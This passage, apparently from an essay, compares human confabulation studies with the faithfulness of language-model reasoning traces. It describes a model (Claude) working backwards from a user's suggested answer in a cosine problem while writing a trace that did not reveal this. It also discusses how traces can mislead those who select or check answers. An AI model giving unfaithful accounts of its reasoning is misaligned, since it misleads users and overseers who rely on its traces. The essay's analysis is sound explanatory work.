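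Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect with jam and tea. People detected no more than a third of the swaps. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that later interviews had ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swapped photographs but were afraid to say so.

The experiment shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, but it does not show that their ordinary explanations are usually false. Some participants gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. The experiment is also weaker evidence about reasoning than Maier's, because people may prefer one face to another without reasoning.

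### Accurate reports without intelligence

An accurate report doesn't prove intelligence either. If Block's machine printed "I found this reply on my tape" after every answer, its explanation would be perfectly faithful. All four combinations are possible:

| | Works out the answer | Doesn't work out the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate report | A pupil adds in columns and shows the working | Block's machine says that it looked up the reply |
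| Inaccurate report | Maier's participants solve the problem and deny using the hint | Block's machine prints invented working |

An unfaithful trace removes one reason for thinking that a model can reason, but it doesn't show that the model can't. Someone whose only evidence was an impressive trace has none left once the trace turns out to be unfaithful. Evidence from new proofs or from changing the model's internal states isn't affected.

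Sometimes researchers find that the process behind a trace is poor reasoning. In the cosine problem, Claude worked backwards from the user's suggested answer, which would have been poor reasoning even if the trace had shown this.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

People rarely have to explain themselves to prove that they can reason, because others see them learn, act and cope with unexpected problems over many years. Maier could watch his participants tie the cords together, and probably few of them had read the solution beforehand. A model's success at a familiar puzzle is weaker evidence of reasoning because the model's training data may contain the answer.

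Maier questioned his participants after they had solved the problem, so what they said couldn't affect the solution. A model writes its trace before it answers, and can use what it has written to produce the answer. The trace is therefore more like a person's rough working on paper than an explanation given afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson limit their conclusion to questions asked seconds or minutes after the event, and accept that people might report their thinking more accurately if someone interrupted them during it.

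Models also seem to reveal more in their reasoning traces than in their final answers. In Young's tests, the traces mentioned misleading clues far more often, though partly because they are much longer.

Human error also doesn't justify trusting an unfaithful trace. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) points out that a developer can have a model write thousands of solutions and keep the one that looks best. If the selection favours polished writing over correct reasoning, it may pick the most misleading solution. The paper therefore considers traces more useful for finding reasons to reject an answer than for certifying that it is right.
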